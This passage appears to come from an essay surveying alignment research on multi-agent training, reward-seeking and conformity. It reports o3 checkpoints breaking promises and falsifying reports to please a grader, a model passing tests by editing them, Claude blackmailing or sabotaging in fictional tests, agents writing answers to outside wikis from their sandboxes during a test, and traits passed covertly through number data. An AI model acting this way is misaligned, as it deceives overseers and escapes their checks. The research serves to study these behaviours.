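Liu and colleagues tried to supply the missing interaction by simulating it. They built three societies of 100 agents, each arranged on a ten-by-ten grid and running on a different OpenAI model (text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 or GPT-4). An agent drafted an answer to one of 9,662 controversial or risky questions, and its neighbours rated the draft and explained their ratings. The agent then revised its answer, using a memory of its past answers to stay consistent. ChatGPT, acting as an observer without memory, scored the results.

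The recordings gave 169,000 training samples, which Liu and colleagues used to train a small model, Alpaca, in three stages. In the first stage, it saw four answers to the same question and learned to favour the one with the highest rating, using the loss

J = J_best + λ Σ max{ J_best − J_i + M(r_best − r_i), 0 }

J_best is the ordinary imitation loss on the best answer, J_i is the loss on each worse answer, and r is an answer's rating. The second term becomes zero once the model makes each worse answer less likely than the best one by a sufficient margin, and M makes that margin larger for answers with lower ratings. In the second stage, the model learned to write the neighbours' criticism. In the third, it learned to respond to a bad answer with the criticism followed by a better answer.

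The table compares the result with those of models that Liu and colleagues trained in other ways. The first two columns are human ratings from 1 to 10, and the last is the share of correct choices on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

| Model | Ordinary requests | Requests with a bad answer appended | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no further training | 5.49 | 2.52 | 30% |
| Imitation of good answers only | 6.31 | 3.49 | 34% |
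| RLHF (an open-source version) | 5.69 | 5.22 | 31% |
| Simulated society, first stage | 6.43 | 6.27 | 40% |
| Simulated society, first two stages | 6.56 | 6.59 | 47% |
| Simulated society, all three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 | 53% |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 | 60% |

Seeing bad answers alongside good ones clearly helped. The most impressive figure, 8.23, is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because the test appended a bad answer to each request and the third stage had trained the model to correct bad answers. The gain on TruthfulQA is better evidence because the simulation did not cover that test's topics.

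The trained model learned from transcripts of other models' discussions and never took part in the society itself. Its values came from the models that ran the society and from a rule that Liu and colleagues gave the agents as an incentive. The researchers acknowledge that the society probably reflects mainstream opinion and treats norms as fixed.

These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the cycle of draft, criticism and revision. Kutasov and colleagues produce training data for Claude with a similar cycle, in which one model performs every step and a written constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act) replaces the neighbours' opinions.

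### Learning what the grader wants

Approval can teach a model to do what people intended, or to do whatever is scored highly by the grader, the automatic process that scores its work. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and measures it by changing what a model believes about its grader.

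Researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both sets described only what each party preferred, not how any model had acted, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

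Højmark and colleagues needed the opposing claims because a model might reasonably guess that one party shares another's wishes. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. In an early trial with a single claim, this model read that European law required a certain coding style, and it adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership must support the law.

Researchers tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are snapshots of the model from different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers asked each checkpoint to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then gave it a task it could finish only by using that tool.

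| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader would reward, whichever side the leadership was on. It was honest 91% of the time when it believed honesty scored well, and an evaluator who saw only those runs would have judged it trustworthy. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

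Højmark and colleagues tested whether later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better. In 14 tests, they set several authorities against each other over trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little, so better absorption is an unlikely explanation.

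Reward hacking strengthened the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that passed coding tasks by editing the tests. Switching the grader's supposed preference changed the original model's choice of coding style by 33 percentage points on average, and the hacking version's by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15.

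The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run of one family of models, on short programming tasks. OpenAI had not released these checkpoints as products, and safety training might have changed the result. But the mechanism is plausible for any learner that depends on approval. Working out what the people in charge accept is close to what Hadfield calls normative competence. These models applied that skill to the grader instead of to the people the grader was supposed to represent.

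Developers could punish a reward-seeking model for breaking promises, but the model may learn only that graders dislike broken promises in situations like the ones where it was punished.

### Teaching the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues found something similar when they tried to stop Claude from blackmailing people. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, kept the transcripts in which Claude resisted, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce them. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three other fictional tests, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

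| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which Claude also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with explanations | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of the right action worked poorly, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Adding reasons to them made the training far more effective. The result in the last row is the most encouraging, because in that data the person faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, yet Claude behaved better when it later faced dilemmas of its own. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour went back up to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit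 the constitution.

Training on scenarios like the tests also made the tests less informative, because it lowered scores on them without reducing misbehaviour in a broader automated audit. The model trained on advice did best in that audit.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, which narrated the characters' thoughts. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many described difficult conversations. Training on a large, well-made set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The method resembles Byrnes's idea of teaching an AGI with labelled videos.

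The models that began with these texts stayed ahead after reinforcement learning. However, that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was a much easier test than the sandbox that Brennan and colleagues describe, which rewards breaking the rule. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training that encourages it.

Their results do not rule out reward-seeking either. A model that had learned that graders reward thoughtful ethical reasoning would also pass these tests. The improvement after training on advice makes this explanation less likely, because advising someone in a chat is very different from acting with tools. However, neither team applied Højmark and colleagues' test to Claude.

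Lindsey (2026), who is also at Anthropic, on the team that studies the internal workings of models, is less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who compared many sets of training data and highlighted the best, since several of the others hardly generalised at all. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. If that trend continues, a model's stated reasons will become weaker evidence of why it acted.

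### A trait that travels in numbers

Liu and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues both trained models on text written by other models. Developers can search such text for harmful content, but a search may miss something. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data unrelated to that trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a student model can pick up a preference from a teacher model's numbers. Researchers tell the teacher to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything other than numbers and train the student on 10,000 of the rest. The student never sees the instruction, but when asked for its favourite animal, it says "cat" more often than it did before training. Cloud and colleagues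 found that a misaligned teacher could also pass on its misalignment through numbers.

Some mathematics makes this less mysterious. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights θ₀, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small training step that moves its weights to θ₀ + εd. The student then trains to match the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. Let the matrix J describe how the outputs on those inputs change when the weights change. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about εJd, so with a squared-error loss and a learning rate of η, the student's first step is

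Δθ = ηε JᵀJd

The dot product of this step with the teacher's direction d is

d · Δθ = ηε ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

Whatever the inputs, the student never moves against the teacher's direction, and it moves in that direction unless Jd is zero. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind. The theorem requires the teacher and student to share a starting point, because otherwise the difference in their outputs would also reflect their other differences. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

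The theorem covers one small step and gives its direction, not its size. Nief and colleagues show how much the size depends on the details of training. They used LoRA, a popular shortcut that leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

The matrices B and A are thin. Their shared dimension r, the rank, limits how complex the correction can be, and the number α sets the correction's scale. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. They kept Qwen's standard opening instruction, "You are Qwen". Before training, 8.9% of its answers mentioned wolves. The table gives the percentages after training.

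| Opening instruction during the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen", as in training | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 16.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 16.8 | 15.5 |
| None | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 10.7 |

With the original instruction, the preference was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. Changing or removing the instruction eliminated most of it. The preference also disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. This is surprising because the theorem applies to full training, but an effect present at the first step can be tiny or fade over thousands of steps. The theorem also does not strictly apply here, because the teacher got its trait from an instruction rather than a change to its weights.

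Much of the effect depended on the word "Qwen". When Nief and colleagues applied the LoRA correction only where the model was reading that word, they recovered most of the preference for some animals. When they applied it everywhere else instead, the preference nearly vanished. The trait was in the student's weights, but it took a familiar context to bring it out.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a reliable channel, which is reassuring about the open models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service trains models. When Claude Sonnet 4 writes training data for Claude Sonnet 4, the teacher and student share a starting point. A careful developer can instead take training data from a model with a different origin. Liu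 and colleagues kept their student's base model out of the simulated society, though for another reason.

### Copying on a wiki

Agents can also influence each other without any training. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on timed questions that required figures from public statistics websites. The agents found they could edit a few small German wikis from inside their sandboxes and began leaving questions and answers there for other agents taking the same test. Nobody had asked them to cooperate. Each agent ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, so anything one group passed to the next went through the wiki pages.

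De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed the full record of edits. They focused on 1,201 usernames under which agents had written on at least one page about the test questions, and studied where the agents wrote, the names they chose and how they worded their messages. In all three, agents chose an option about as often as it appeared in what they could see. A page that made up a fifth of the last hundred edits attracted about a fifth of the newcomers who added to an existing page. If two in ten recent usernames contained "Scout", so did about two in ten new ones. A page's current visibility affected agents' choices far more than how many agents had used it before.

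For wording, De Marzo and colleagues compared 17 pairs of competing forms. The probability that an agent wrote form A was

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) ρ

where ρ is A's share of the examples in view. The floors μ_A and μ_B are the probabilities that the agent writes A or B out of habit, regardless of what it sees. The last column of the table follows from the formula if each group of agents reads only what the previous group wrote. It shows how many groups it takes for an initial push towards one form to lose half its effect.

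| Kind of choice | Example | μ_A + μ_B | Groups until the push halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms invented on the wiki | "R4" or "#4" for the fourth question | 0.09 | about 7 |
| Near-synonyms | "relay" or "bridge" | 0.23 | about 3 |
| Typographic habits | "1,234" or "1234" | 0.28 | about 2 |

The floors come from training and pull the group back towards what the model would have written anyway. New terms have almost no floor, so whoever writes first has a lasting influence. De Marzo and colleagues worry that the same is true of new procedures and new claims about the right answer, which someone could plant on a page without any access to the models. They measured names and phrasing but did not test whether agents copied wrong answers, so this remains uncertain. They also had to use what was visible at the time to infer what each agent had read.

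None of this changed any model's weights, so deleting the pages would have ended the wiki's small culture unless a developer had already collected the pages as training data.

### Majorities that outlast their cause

The agents on the wiki copied roughly in proportion to what they saw. Stronger conformity, in which agents favour the majority by more than its share, can leave a group stuck on one opinion. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They typically simulated 50 copies of one model. At each step, one copy saw the other copies' opinions and chose which of the two opposing opinions to support. It had no memory and did not see its own earlier choice.

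Let m be the difference between the two camps as a share of the group, so m is 1 if everyone supports the first opinion and −1 if everyone supports the second. For almost every model and pair of opinions, the probability of choosing the first was close to

P(m) = ½ { 1 + tanh[β(m + h)] }

Here β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h is its own bias towards the first opinion.

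Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent picks the opinion it is biased towards 60% of the time, so support for that opinion grows. If only 20% of the group holds it, an agent picks it just 12% of the time, and support shrinks. The tipping point is about 40%. If support starts below that, it falls until only 3 or 4% of the group holds the opinion, even though every member would lean towards it in an evenly split group.

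Stubborn agents, which never change their minds, can push a group past this point. According to the theory, about 15 of them would be enough to tip these 50 agents away from their preferred opinion, and the group would keep its new opinion after the stubborn agents had left. De Marzo and colleagues saw this happen with Gemma 3 27B when the opinions were "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". They added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them, and the group kept its new position. On renewable energy, the same model returned to its original view even after the researchers had added and removed 225 stubborn agents.

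The trap exists only if β is above 1 and the model's bias, in either direction, is smaller than

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

More than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. When the researchers started groups with 95% of members on the disfavoured side, the formula correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that recovered.

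In this study, "misaligned" describes a group that ends up favouring the option its members were biased against, whether or not anyone would be harmed. One pair of options was cats and dogs. The agents saw only a list of opinions, without arguments, and the researchers had turned the models' reasoning off or down to a minimum. An agent that refuses to help with a crime may resist a majority much better than one choosing between two slogans.

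In the formula, training sets β and the bias h, and the context supplies m. When β is 2, a bias above about 0.27 removes the trap, but a group with such a strong bias would also be harder to correct when the bias was wrong. De Marzo and colleagues report that more capable models follow majorities more closely. If β rose from 2 to 4, the bias needed to escape the trap would double to about 0.54.
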